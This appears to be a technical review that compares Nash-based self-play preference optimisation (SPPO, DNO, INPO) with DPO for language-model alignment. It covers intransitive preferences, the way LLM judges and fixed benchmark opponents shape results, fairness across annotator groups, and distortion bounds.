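A shared oracle makes a comparison with DPO fairer, but it doesn't show that the game caused a gain. SPPO, DNO and INPO use a game because preferences may be intransitive. If the oracle's preferences contain no cycles, a Nash policy and a reward maximiser may be the same policy. If they do, the two policies can differ, but the reward maximiser can still score higher on a benchmark with one fixed opponent.

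### When both methods have the same target

Suppose a Bradley-Terry score r lies behind the oracle, and let y* be the highest-scoring answer to a prompt. For every other answer y,

P(y* ≻ y) = σ( r(y*) − r(y) ) ≥ σ(0) = 1/2

A policy that always gives y* therefore wins at least half its comparisons with any opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy wins exactly half against a copy of itself. So the policy that always gives y* is a Nash policy and maximises the score. If no other answer ties with y*, this is the only Nash policy, since a policy that sometimes gives a worse answer wins less than half its comparisons with y*.

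The proof holds for any oracle with a Condorcet winner, even one whose preferences break the Bradley-Terry rule. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can explain, and a cyclic part, and notes that intransitivity appears when the cyclic part dominates. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the scores put answer 1 ahead of answer 3 by 1.79 in log-odds. The cyclic part reduces that lead by only 0.41, and answer 1 still beats both of the others.

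A Nash method could still have an advantage when the preferences contain no cycle, because a Bradley-Terry model that fits them poorly can rank the Condorcet winner second, as in the earlier 55-to-45 example. The Nash policy needs to mix answers only when no answer beats or ties with all the rest.

### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the two targets differ even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. The reward maximiser weights each answer by its score, and the Nash policy π* weights it by its win rate:

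- reward maximiser: π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )
- Nash policy: π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / β )

The second formula has π* on both sides, so it describes a fixed point. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that it has exactly one solution.

If the reference model gives two answers equally often, their scores differ by 2, and β = 0.5, the reward maximiser gives the better answer 98% of the time. The better answer beats the other with probability 0.88, so its win rate against any mixture of the two is 0.38 higher than the other answer's. With that difference, the Nash policy gives the better answer only 68% of the time.

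A smaller β in the game would make the policies match in this example. With more answers, no single β will generally make them match, because win rates level off as score differences grow. Both policies still favour the same answers more than the reference model does, but by different amounts. A benchmark gap between two penalised methods may therefore reflect how far each model moved from its reference, even when the preferences contain no cycle.

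### A cycle against a fixed opponent

Now let A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each with probability 0.8. Without a penalty, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. The table shows win rates against opponents that always give the same answer. Each policy's lowest win rate in the table is also its worst case over all opponents, because its win rate against a mixed opponent is a weighted average of the three columns.

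| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C a third each (Nash) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Always C | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | 50% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

If a benchmark's reference model always gives A, the Nash policy scores 50% and a policy that always gives C scores 80%. The policy that always gives C loses four comparisons in five to B, but the benchmark never tests it against B. The benchmark also cannot distinguish the Nash policy from other policies that score 50% against A, although one of them wins only 20% of comparisons in its worst case.

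AlpacaEval compares each answer with one reference answer y₀ per prompt, so the judge's preference P(y ≻ y₀ | x) gives every possible answer a single number. The policy with the highest expected raw win rate picks the answer with the highest number on each prompt. That policy is a reward maximiser, and a Nash policy can at best equal its score.

The choice of opponent also affects rankings of real models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 models on AlpacaEval prompts and ranked them 20 times, using a different model as the fixed opponent each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, any two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position. Some of these changes may come from sampling error between models of similar strength, so they do not measure intransitivity by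 themselves.

To remedy this, Xu and colleagues propose running a round-robin tournament and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. With length control, this method raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. A tournament depends less on any one opponent, but it still measures an average. Every policy in the table averages 50% over A, B and C, so a tournament against those three opponents would give them all the same rating.

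### Whether cycles reached the training data

Whatever raised DNO's win rate, it was not learning from cyclic labels, because each answer to a prompt had a single rubric score.

SPPO's data may have contained preference cycles, because PairRM can represent them. Choosing pairs by average PairRM score reduces each answer's results to one number, but the multiplicative-weights update also relies on an average. In a balanced cycle among equally frequent answers, every answer's average win rate is one half, so SPPO's loss would not change their probabilities, while DPO would still train on a chosen and a rejected answer.

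Over several rounds, a cycle should change which answer has the highest average. If the model mostly writes A, C does best, and once C becomes common, B does best. But the three-round SPPO run used new prompts in each round, so it never tracked a cycle on one prompt. Any cycling would have had to carry over between prompts.

Wu and colleagues could have counted cycles without any new comparisons, because PairRM had already compared every pair of the five sampled answers, which form ten groups of three. The share of prompts on which none of the five answers beat all the others would be more useful. They don't report either figure. When they estimated win rates from only two answers, no cycle could enter the estimates, and the LC win rate was just 0.3 points lower than with five.

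INPO's results provide a stronger test. INPO beat iterative DPO by 14.1 LC points when its oracle was the general preference model, and by 9.3 points when its oracle was a Bradley-Terry reward model, which cannot produce cyclic preferences. So INPO kept about two thirds of its lead without cyclic preferences. The other third may come from cycles, but it may also come from a difference in the two oracles' accuracy.

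### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu and colleagues also counted cycles on single prompts. They had the judge compare each pair of answers from three models in both orders, then averaged the results. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the verdicts were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, depending on which three models were compared. The rate was highest for Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, Claude 3 Sonnet and the March 2023 GPT-4, which are similar in strength.

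GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences formed a cycle 21% to 23% of the time. Three independent coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so we can learn little about the answers from a rate this high. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts.

Position bias does not explain every cycle, because some of GPT-4 Turbo's cycles occurred on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

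Newer judges vary widely in how often they violate transitivity. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models on its Quora data. On its other dataset, GDPval, the correlation was only −0.25 across the 13 models left after excluding those with strong position bias, too few to distinguish it from zero.

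These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a Nash policy could gain. Suppose that all of GPT-4 Turbo's cycles were genuine and as strong as the 0.8 example, and that no other answer beat all three answers in a cycle. Mixing the three would raise the guaranteed win rate on those prompts from 20% to 50%. That would add 1.2 to 2.5 points over the whole benchmark, but only against an opponent that exploits every cycle. The estimate is rough because other answers could create more cycles or beat all the answers in an existing one.

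Researchers also disagree about whether a policy should respond to these cycles at all. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats them mainly as random errors and filters them out before training, but acknowledges that this may remove valid preferences when answers excel in different ways. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes instead that a model switches between several consistent rankings, and that the cycle appears only when its choices are pooled. Pooling different people's choices can also produce cycles, as in the tenants example and the three-rater example in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026).

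At the level of whole models, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 they compared when they averaged both answer orders, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. A Bradley-Terry model would then predict that GPT-4 Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%, which still leaves the order of the three models consistent.

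### Replacing the oracle with one that can represent cycles

An experiment in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the value of cyclic preferences. Their General Preference Model (GPM) gives each answer a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest case, the vector is a point on a circle at angle θ, and the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are proportional to sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), so three points spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle. GPM processes each answer only once, whereas PairRM has to process every pair.

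Researchers built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback around criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50.0% to 62.9% for a Bradley-Terry model. Any fixed ranking must get at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong, so a Bradley-Terry model could achieve at most 66.7% on balanced data. The test shows that the GPM can learn cycles built into the data, but not how often cycles occur naturally.

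The GPM also did better on RewardBench, a test for reward models, scoring 82.3% against 74.9% when both models had 2 billion parameters. Each RewardBench item is a choice between two answers, which cannot form a cycle, so the GPM may have advantages unrelated to intransitivity.

The downstream experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each kind of model as the oracle, using SPPO and General Preference Optimization (GPO), a variant that replaces win rates with average log-odds. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three rounds, with the LC win rate first and the raw win rate second.

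| Oracle size and method | Bradley-Terry oracle | GPM oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 40.01 / 42.12 | 36.06 / 45.61 |
| 2 billion, GPO | 42.21 / 44.20 | 37.74 / 48.25 |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 42.55 / 40.92 | 39.45 / 41.64 |
| 8 billion, GPO | 40.37 / 38.56 | 38.98 / 41.54 |

Models trained with the GPM had a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons across the three rounds, but a lower length-controlled (LC) win rate in ten of them. They also wrote longer answers in every comparison, 65% longer in the last GPO run with the larger oracle. The paper's claim of better downstream performance relies on the raw scores. After length control, the GPM's ability to represent cycles brought no visible benefit on this benchmark, though most of the final LC differences are less than two standard errors.

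### SPPO's models against each other

In the cross-play comparison, Wu and colleagues had PairRM compare ten models: the starting Mistral model and three successive versions each from DPO, IPO and SPPO. Every method's later versions beat its earlier ones. SPPO and IPO both beat DPO in all rounds. SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds, but IPO's last model beat SPPO's.

GPT-4 Turbo reversed the order of the last two models on AlpacaEval. SPPO had a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% and a raw win rate of 31.02%, compared with 20.06% and 22.47% for IPO. IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's averaged 2,163, which fits the explanation that IPO exploited PairRM's length bias.

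Even so, the model with the better benchmark score lost to a known opponent in the game it had trained on. In this experiment, a higher AlpacaEval score did not mean a model was closer to a Nash policy.

Wu and colleagues cite Calandriello and colleagues (2024), who showed that repeating IPO on self-play data also amounts to seeking a Nash policy. IPO is therefore not simply a reward-maximising baseline, and the table shows two Nash methods beating DPO under their own oracle. But the results Wu and colleagues describe fit a single ranking with the last IPO model at the top, so better optimisation of a transitive preference could explain them too.

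### Why a Nash method could still be better

A defender of these methods can accept all this and argue that the game led to a better loss. Wu and colleagues make a version of this argument. Let a be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability, multiplied by β, and b the same for the rejected answer. When the oracle names a certain winner and only one pair is available, the losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(a − b)
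- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

Suppose training makes both answers less likely, with a = −1 and b = −2. The difference is 1, so IPO's loss is zero, and DPO's is the same as it would be at a = 1/2 and b = −1/2. SPPO's loss is 4.5 in the first case and zero in the second. Unlike the other two losses, SPPO's penalises the drop in the chosen answer's probability, and it does so even when preferences are transitive.

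The SPPO runs with Bradley-Terry oracles fit this defence. They reached LC win rates of 40.0% and 42.6%, so SPPO can work well when its oracle's preferences have no cycles. But *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports no comparable DPO run, so these results don't show that the loss caused the improvement.

Win rates may also be safer to optimise than scores, because a reward model can mistakenly give one answer an enormous score, whereas a win rate can't exceed 1. Rosset and colleagues add that a reward function can become outdated as the policy starts to write different answers. Comparing each answer with the current policy's answers updates the target every round, although the oracle can still be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

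### Looking for the opponent that wins

To test the Nash property itself, researchers need to search for the strongest opponent. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, define the duality gap, a measure of exploitability:

gap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂)

If the strongest opponent beats π with probability p, the gap is 2p − 1. In the 0.8 cycle, the gap is 0 for the even mixture, 0.15 for the policy that gives A half the time, and 0.6 for the policy that always gives C.

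Hosseini and colleagues also show how to compute a Nash policy over a limited set of answers. They sample up to 64 answers per prompt, use a preference model to compare every pair, and solve a linear program for the best mixture. They prove the gap is at most three times the preference model's error multiplied by a coverage term. For an ordinary language model, that term is one divided by the probability of its least likely answer, so the bound is far too loose to replace a measurement.

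Their main experiments report win rates against a fixed reference answer, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, so they don't measure the gap. On UltraFeedback, the mixture raised the win rate from 23.9% to 48.8%. This shows that choosing among 64 answers helps, but not how the mixture would do against an opponent chosen to beat it.

Cross-play is the easiest place to start. Researchers can compare all their checkpoints with one another, including DPO and IPO models and models that write unusually long or short answers, and report each policy's lowest win rate. They should use half of the prompts to find the opponent each policy does worst against, and the other half to measure its win rate against that opponent. Otherwise chance will make every policy look exploitable. With nine equally good opponents, 805 prompts and independent errors, the lowest measured win rate would be about 2.6 points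 too low.

A stronger test would train a new opponent to beat the policy being tested. If that policy is frozen, an answer's win rate against it is an ordinary reward, which standard reinforcement learning can maximise. If the new opponent wins 60% of fresh comparisons, the gap is at least 0.2. If it doesn't win a majority, a better-trained opponent still might, so the SPPO and DPO models should face opponents given the same amount of training.

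The first judge should be the oracle from training, because its preferences define the game. A second judge could then show whether the result carries over to other preferences. For INPO, the payoff must also include the KL penalty. At the penalty strength used in its experiments, an opponent whose KL divergence from the reference model is 60 higher than INPO's could win 60% of comparisons, and INPO's policy could still be the Nash policy of the penalised game.

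## Ask whose preferences the win rate averages

A policy can be unbeatable on average and still lose most of its comparisons according to some annotators. The Nash guarantee of winning at least half the time applies to the oracle's preference function, and if that function averages many people's verdicts, it no longer shows who disagreed with whom. A benchmark win rate doesn't show this either, and it comes from a single judge whose preferences may match one group's better than another's.

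### Three measures of fairness between annotators

Suppose the annotators fall into groups, with group k making up a share pₖ of them. Let Pₖ(y ≻ y' | x) be the probability that a random member of group k prefers y to y'. The preference of a random annotator is then a weighted sum:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = Σₖ pₖ · Pₖ(y ≻ y' | x)

Win rates add up in the same way. If Wₖ is a policy's win rate against some opponent according to group k, its overall win rate is Σₖ pₖWₖ. Multi-annotator fairness concerns the separate values of Wₖ, and people who call a policy fair may have any of these measures in mind:

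- **Average win rate**, Σₖ pₖWₖ. Large groups count for more, and a gain for one group can offset a loss for another.
- **Worst-group win rate**, the smallest Wₖ. Only the group that fares worst counts, however small it is.
- **Proportional representation.** Each group's favourite answer should appear about as often as the group's share of the annotators. This measure needs no opponent.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a proportional target as an alternative to both reward maximisation and Nash policies. The choice of measure is partly political. Cai and colleagues observe that methods for combining the interests of several groups behave very differently depending on the formula they use.

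An example with two answers shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. A beats B with probability 0.6, so A is the Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always gives A. If the opponent gives A or B with equal probability, half the comparisons are between identical answers, and each of these counts as half a win. The Nash policy wins all the other comparisons when the majority judges and loses them all when the minority does, so its win rate is 75% with the majority and 25% with the minority.

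| Policy | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (Nash) | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 55% | 45% | 51% |
| A and B half the time each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always B | 25% | 75% | 45% |

The Nash policy is four points ahead of the proportional policy on average win rate but 20 points behind on worst-group win rate. The even mixture has a higher worst-group win rate than both, so proportional representation and worst-group fairness also lead to different choices of policy.

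A judge with the majority's taste would score the Nash policy at 75% and the proportional policy at 55%. This 20-point lead is five times the lead among all annotators. On 805 such prompts it would exceed eight standard errors, so the benchmark would precisely measure one group's taste. A judge with the minority's taste would reverse the order, scoring the Nash policy at 25% and the proportional policy at 45%.

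Group win rates also depend on the opponent. If the opponent always gives A, the Nash policy ties every comparison and scores 50% with both groups, although the minority never gets the answer it prefers. The proportional policy scores 30% with the majority and 70% with the minority, so its worst-group win rate is now 30%, below the Nash policy's 50%. A policy that serves a minority poorly can therefore look fair when the reference model has the same fault.

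The conflict arises because one policy has to serve everyone. A model that knew each user's group could give A to the majority and B to the minority, and win 75% of its comparisons against the random opponent in each group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses a similar example with two equal groups to show that a policy that adapts to the user can outperform every fixed mixture.

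### Different groups behind the same average

Nobody can recover the groups from the weighted sum. In each of these three populations, A beats B with probability 0.6, and the opponent again answers at random.

| Population | Win rate of "always A" in each group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 75% and 25% | 55% |
| Everyone picks A six times in ten | 55% for everyone | 55% |
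| 75% pick A four times in five, 25% always prefer B | 65% and 25% | 55% |

The Nash policy, the average win rate and the expected DPO loss depend on the annotators only through P, so they are the same in all three populations. But the worst-group win rate is 25% in two of the populations and 55% in the third. It therefore cannot be computed from P alone, and neither more prompts nor a more accurate estimate of P would help.

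Horwitz and colleagues make the same criticism of Nash methods in general. An answer that some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. The general form of their loss allows a risk measure over annotator groups, but a developer must know each group's preferences to use it. Their main analysis applies the risk measure to the opponent's answers instead.

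Repeated verdicts from the same person would distinguish some of these populations. If each annotator judged the pair twice, the two verdicts would always match in the first population but only 52% of the time in the second. Preference datasets often lack this information. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study unlabeled users who may each supply a single comparison, and conclude that it is then impossible to sort them into clusters. More comparisons per person would not help a method that pools them all.

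A language model judge's verdicts contain even less information about the population, because they don't depend on the annotators. If the shares in the example changed from 60/40 to 40/60, every AlpacaEval score would stay the same.

### What agreement with Chatbot Arena covers

The usual defence of these judges is that their rankings agree with people's. Tsai and colleagues note that length-controlled AlpacaEval, with its default judge and opponent, correlates strongly with Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues put the correlation at 95.0%, and Arena-Hard's developers reported 98.6% with style control.

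That is good evidence that the benchmarks can sort models by general popularity. But the figures compare two rankings of models, and each model's position in either ranking already averages over different preferences. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley-Terry model to the votes of users with different preferences. This amounts to ranking models by their Borda scores, the share of comparisons each one wins. Visitors vote on the replies to their own questions, so a typical pair of replies gets only one vote, which can't show whether users disagree about it.

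A high correlation also leaves room for many errors between neighbours on the list. Suppose a benchmark reproduces Chatbot Arena's order of 20 models exactly, and a minority would swap first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model moves by one place, so the squared differences in rank sum to 20, and the rank correlation between the benchmark and the minority's order is

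1 − 6 · 20 / (20 · (20² − 1)) = 0.985

For this minority, the benchmark misorders all ten neighbouring pairs and still correlates at 98.5%, because nearly everyone agrees about models that are far apart in quality and those pairs dominate the correlation. Self-play methods and iterative DPO are usually compared using two models of the same size and starting point, and a difference in taste could most easily decide the order of models that similar.

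A judge's agreement with humans on single verdicts can mislead in a similar way if the human label is a majority vote. In the 60/40 population, a judge that always picks A agrees with the majority label every time, but it agrees with a random annotator 60% of the time and never agrees with the minority.

### Judges that pick a winner when people split

Studying how judges treat disputed pairs requires separate verdicts from several people on each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained these verdicts for two datasets whose developers had released only aggregated labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with each pair judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Most of the prompts came from real users.

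Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverged.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from taste rather than from mistakes, which it would be sensible to average away. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. The sorting involved judgment, and the three people who did it agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

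The verbosity figures matter for the length-controlled win rate because it corrects only for the judge's preference for longer answers, while annotators disagree about whether extra length is good at all. If a model's answers grow from 1,700 to 2,200 characters, the adjusted score doesn't count the change as a loss, as someone who wants short answers would, or as a gain, as someone who wants detail would.

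Zhang and colleagues then gave disputed and undisputed pairs to a language model with Arena-Hard's judging prompt. The table shows how often the model picked a winner instead of a tie.

| Annotators' verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

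On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was seven points less decisive about disputed pairs, but the difference disappeared when the preferences on both sides were strong. If this test used the same 500 held-out pairs per dataset as the study's other experiments, about 120 of the HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. The standard error on the 57.3% for those pairs would then be 4.5 points, and the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

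Zhang and colleagues conclude that such judges promote the majority's preference. The table supports a narrower claim, because it shows how often the judge took a side but not which side it took. In MultiPref, annotators can split three to one or two to two on a disputed pair, and a two-to-two split has no majority. To find out whom a judge agrees with, a researcher would have to compare its verdicts with those of each annotator or group.

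The judge did clearly favor certain kinds of answers when annotators disagreed. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it chose the one that suggested a solution 74% of the time, and it rejected plain statements of inability 71% of the time.

On WildBench, another benchmark with real users' prompts and a language model as judge, Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive. In the 21 cases where the responses differed on whether to comply, the one that complied always won. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost five times. Six cases are a small sample, but the result is consistent with a separate test in which answers covering several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10 and requests for clarification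 averaged 6.9.

A training method could thus raise its win rate by settling open questions the way the judge would. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. Removing them would be fairer to cautious models but would also discard the prompts that most clearly show unequal treatment of annotators.

The preference oracle can have the same fault. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the two datasets and tested whether predicted preferences close to 50% identified strongly disputed pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more divided than a random undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Models that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did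 better, at 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The test didn't include PairRM or INPO's preference model, but a developer can't assume that an oracle's output of 60% means that 60% of people prefer the answer.

### Populations for which a Nash policy mixes

Nash methods were meant to represent diverse people. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) suggest reading P(y ≻ y' | x) as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y to y', and describe a population for which the Nash policy treats people more evenly than a reward maximiser does.

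The population has three types of people and three answers. Each type cares about only one pair and is indifferent between the others:

- type 1 prefers answer 2 to answer 1
- type 2 prefers answer 1 to answer 3
- type 3 prefers answer 3 to answer 2

If the types are equally common, each of these preferences wins two thirds of the votes on its pair, because the indifferent types split evenly. The preferences form a cycle, and the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If type 1 shrinks from 33.3% to 32.3% of the population and the other two grow to 33.8% each, the Nash policy moves only slightly, to 33.8% for answers 1 and 2 and 32.3% for answer 3. A reward maximiser gives answer 1 every time, because answer 1 now scores slightly higher than the others. If type 1 grew by one percentage point instead, the reward maximiser would always give answer 2.

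The win rates for each type support the claim that the Nash policy is fairer here. When the types are equally common and the opponent picks among the three answers at random, the Nash policy, an even mixture of the answers, wins 50% of the time with every type. Always giving answer 1 wins 67% of the time with type 2, 50% with type 3 and 33% with type 1.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the idea in simulation with SPO, a self-play algorithm distinct from SPPO. They combined three populations in various proportions. Each population ranked three options consistently, but the pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the exact Nash policy across these proportions, while training with a reward model typically ended at a policy that always chose one option. The comparison was demanding because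 Swamy and colleagues kept updating the reward model throughout training.

These results show that self-play can find the Nash policy of a small cyclic game. Swamy and colleagues' other experiments used simulated robots, not language models. Munos and colleagues trained language models on a summarisation task, but another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results. None of these experiments measured how a trained language model's win rate varied between groups of people.

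Both examples also need a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles should be common. They prove that under the Luce model, a probabilistic model of preferences, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast. They also prove that the same model satisfies, with high probability, a condition under which Nash methods preserve minority preferences.

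How much this matters in practice depends on whether real annotators resemble the model and on how many answers are compared. With three answers and a large number of annotators who rank them at random, a majority cycle occurs only about 8.8% of the time. Annotators who share some tastes would usually produce fewer cycles. Even when a cycle occurs, another answer may beat every answer in it.

### When a majority agrees on one answer

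Voting theorists call the Nash policy of the unpenalised game the maximal lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when the policy mixes answers because of a cycle in the preferences, the mixture reflects the disagreement. But when there is a Condorcet winner, that answer gets all the probability.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a randomised Nash policy avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy, but in the 60/40 example the Nash policy never gives 40% of the annotators the answer they want. A Nash policy can have the same problem in one of their own motivating examples, in which two halves of a population prefer different options and a tiny error in the reward model leads the policy to serve only one half. At exactly 50/50, every policy is a Nash policy of the unpenalised game, including one that serves a single half. If the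 oracle puts the split at 51/49, the only Nash policy always gives the larger group its preferred option.

Changing the payoff does not easily remove the majority's control. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) considers games whose payoff is a function Ψ of the preference probability. Such a game always selects the Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2. Any increasing function meets this condition, including the log-odds that General Preference Optimization uses in place of win rates. Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, the majority's answer therefore still receives all the probability.

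The penalty softens the outcome. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the Nash policy of the penalised game gives A with probability σ(0.1 / β), where 0.1 is the majority's margin over one half. With β = 0.25 this is 60%, which matches the majority's share only by coincidence. With β = 0.1 it is 73%, and at the penalty strength in INPO's experiments, about 0.0017, the odds in favour of A are e⁶⁰ to 1. These results would be the same if there were no minority and everyone chose A 60% of the time.

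*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* lists several other desirable properties of the maximal lottery, including population consistency, which means that if the same lottery is right for two groups separately, it is also right for the merged group. Population consistency doesn't help when the groups want different lotteries.

Another property, cloning consistency, means that adding near-copies of an answer does not change the chances of the others. It matters for language models because they often sample the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the 60/40 example also includes B*, a copy of B with a typing error, which everyone likes a little less than B. Answer A still beats both by 60 to 40, so the Nash policy still gives A. But a Borda count now ranks B above A, because B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with B*, an average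 of 70%, against 60% for A. Bradley-Terry rewards follow the same order, so a reward maximiser could switch from A to B because of a typing error. The Nash policy is more stable here, though its stability favours the majority.

All these results assume that P records people's preferences correctly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) examines what happens when some people are indifferent but have to pick an answer anyway. The Nash objective still yields the maximal lottery if they pick at random, an assumption the paper considers reasonable when the two answers appear in random order. The assumption could fail if indifferent people tend to pick the longer answer. Suppose 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B and half have no preference. With random picks, A gets 55% of the votes. If B is longer and the indifferent half picks the longer answer 70% of the time, A's share falls to 45% and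 the Nash policy switches to B.

### A guarantee for the average user

Gölz and colleagues make the best theoretical case for Nash methods over DPO in a divided population. They measure utility instead of win rate, using a number between 0 and 1 for how much each user values each answer. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the average utility they could have had.

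Comparisons lose information about utility because they reveal less about how strongly someone prefers an answer than about which answer they prefer. If 60% of users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, the average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. If everyone reliably picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the votes and the Nash policy gives A, with a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.94.

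Noise in people's choices can correct this. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows an individual Bradley-Terry model, choosing A with probability σ(b · [u(A) − u(B)]), where u is the user's utility and b (β in their notation) measures how reliably choices follow it. With b = 5, members of the majority choose A only 62% of the time because they barely prefer it to B, while the minority almost never chooses A. A's share of the vote falls to 38%, so the Nash policy gives B.

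With unlimited comparisons, the worst-case distortion of the Nash policy is

(b / 2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

Nash optimisation guarantees a distortion of at most 1.08 when b = 1 and 2.53 when b = 5. No method can guarantee a lower distortion when each user supplies one comparison. DPO, which is equivalent to reward maximisation in this analysis, has a distortion of at least about b when b is large, roughly twice the Nash bound. Limiting the KL divergence from the reference model leaves the Nash bound unchanged, but DPO's distortion can then grow exponentially with b.

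This advantage does not depend on preference cycles, and it concerns exactly the users whom one Bradley-Terry model for everybody misrepresents. It does depend on the idealised assumptions that everyone shares the same b and a common utility scale, that the comparisons come from the users themselves, and that the method solves the game exactly for each prompt. A worst-case bound doesn't predict which method will do better for a typical population. SPPO, DNO and INPO each took their training preferences from one model and only approximated a Nash policy, so their gains over DPO do not test the theorem.

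Average utility can hide a neglected group, just as an average win rate can. In the 60/40 example, suppose each annotator values their favourite answer at 1 and the other at 0. Always giving A yields an average utility of 0.6. No single policy for everyone can do better, so the distortion in this population is 1, the best possible value. But the minority gets a utility of 0, when a policy made for them would give them 1.

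Brodkey and colleagues therefore compute distortion for each group separately, relative to the best fixed policy for that group. By training a policy that takes the user's groups into account, they extend the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a list set in advance, even if the groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under the Nash policy, which means the group got about 78% of the value available to it. Under their policy, the distortion was 1.08 and the group got about 93%.

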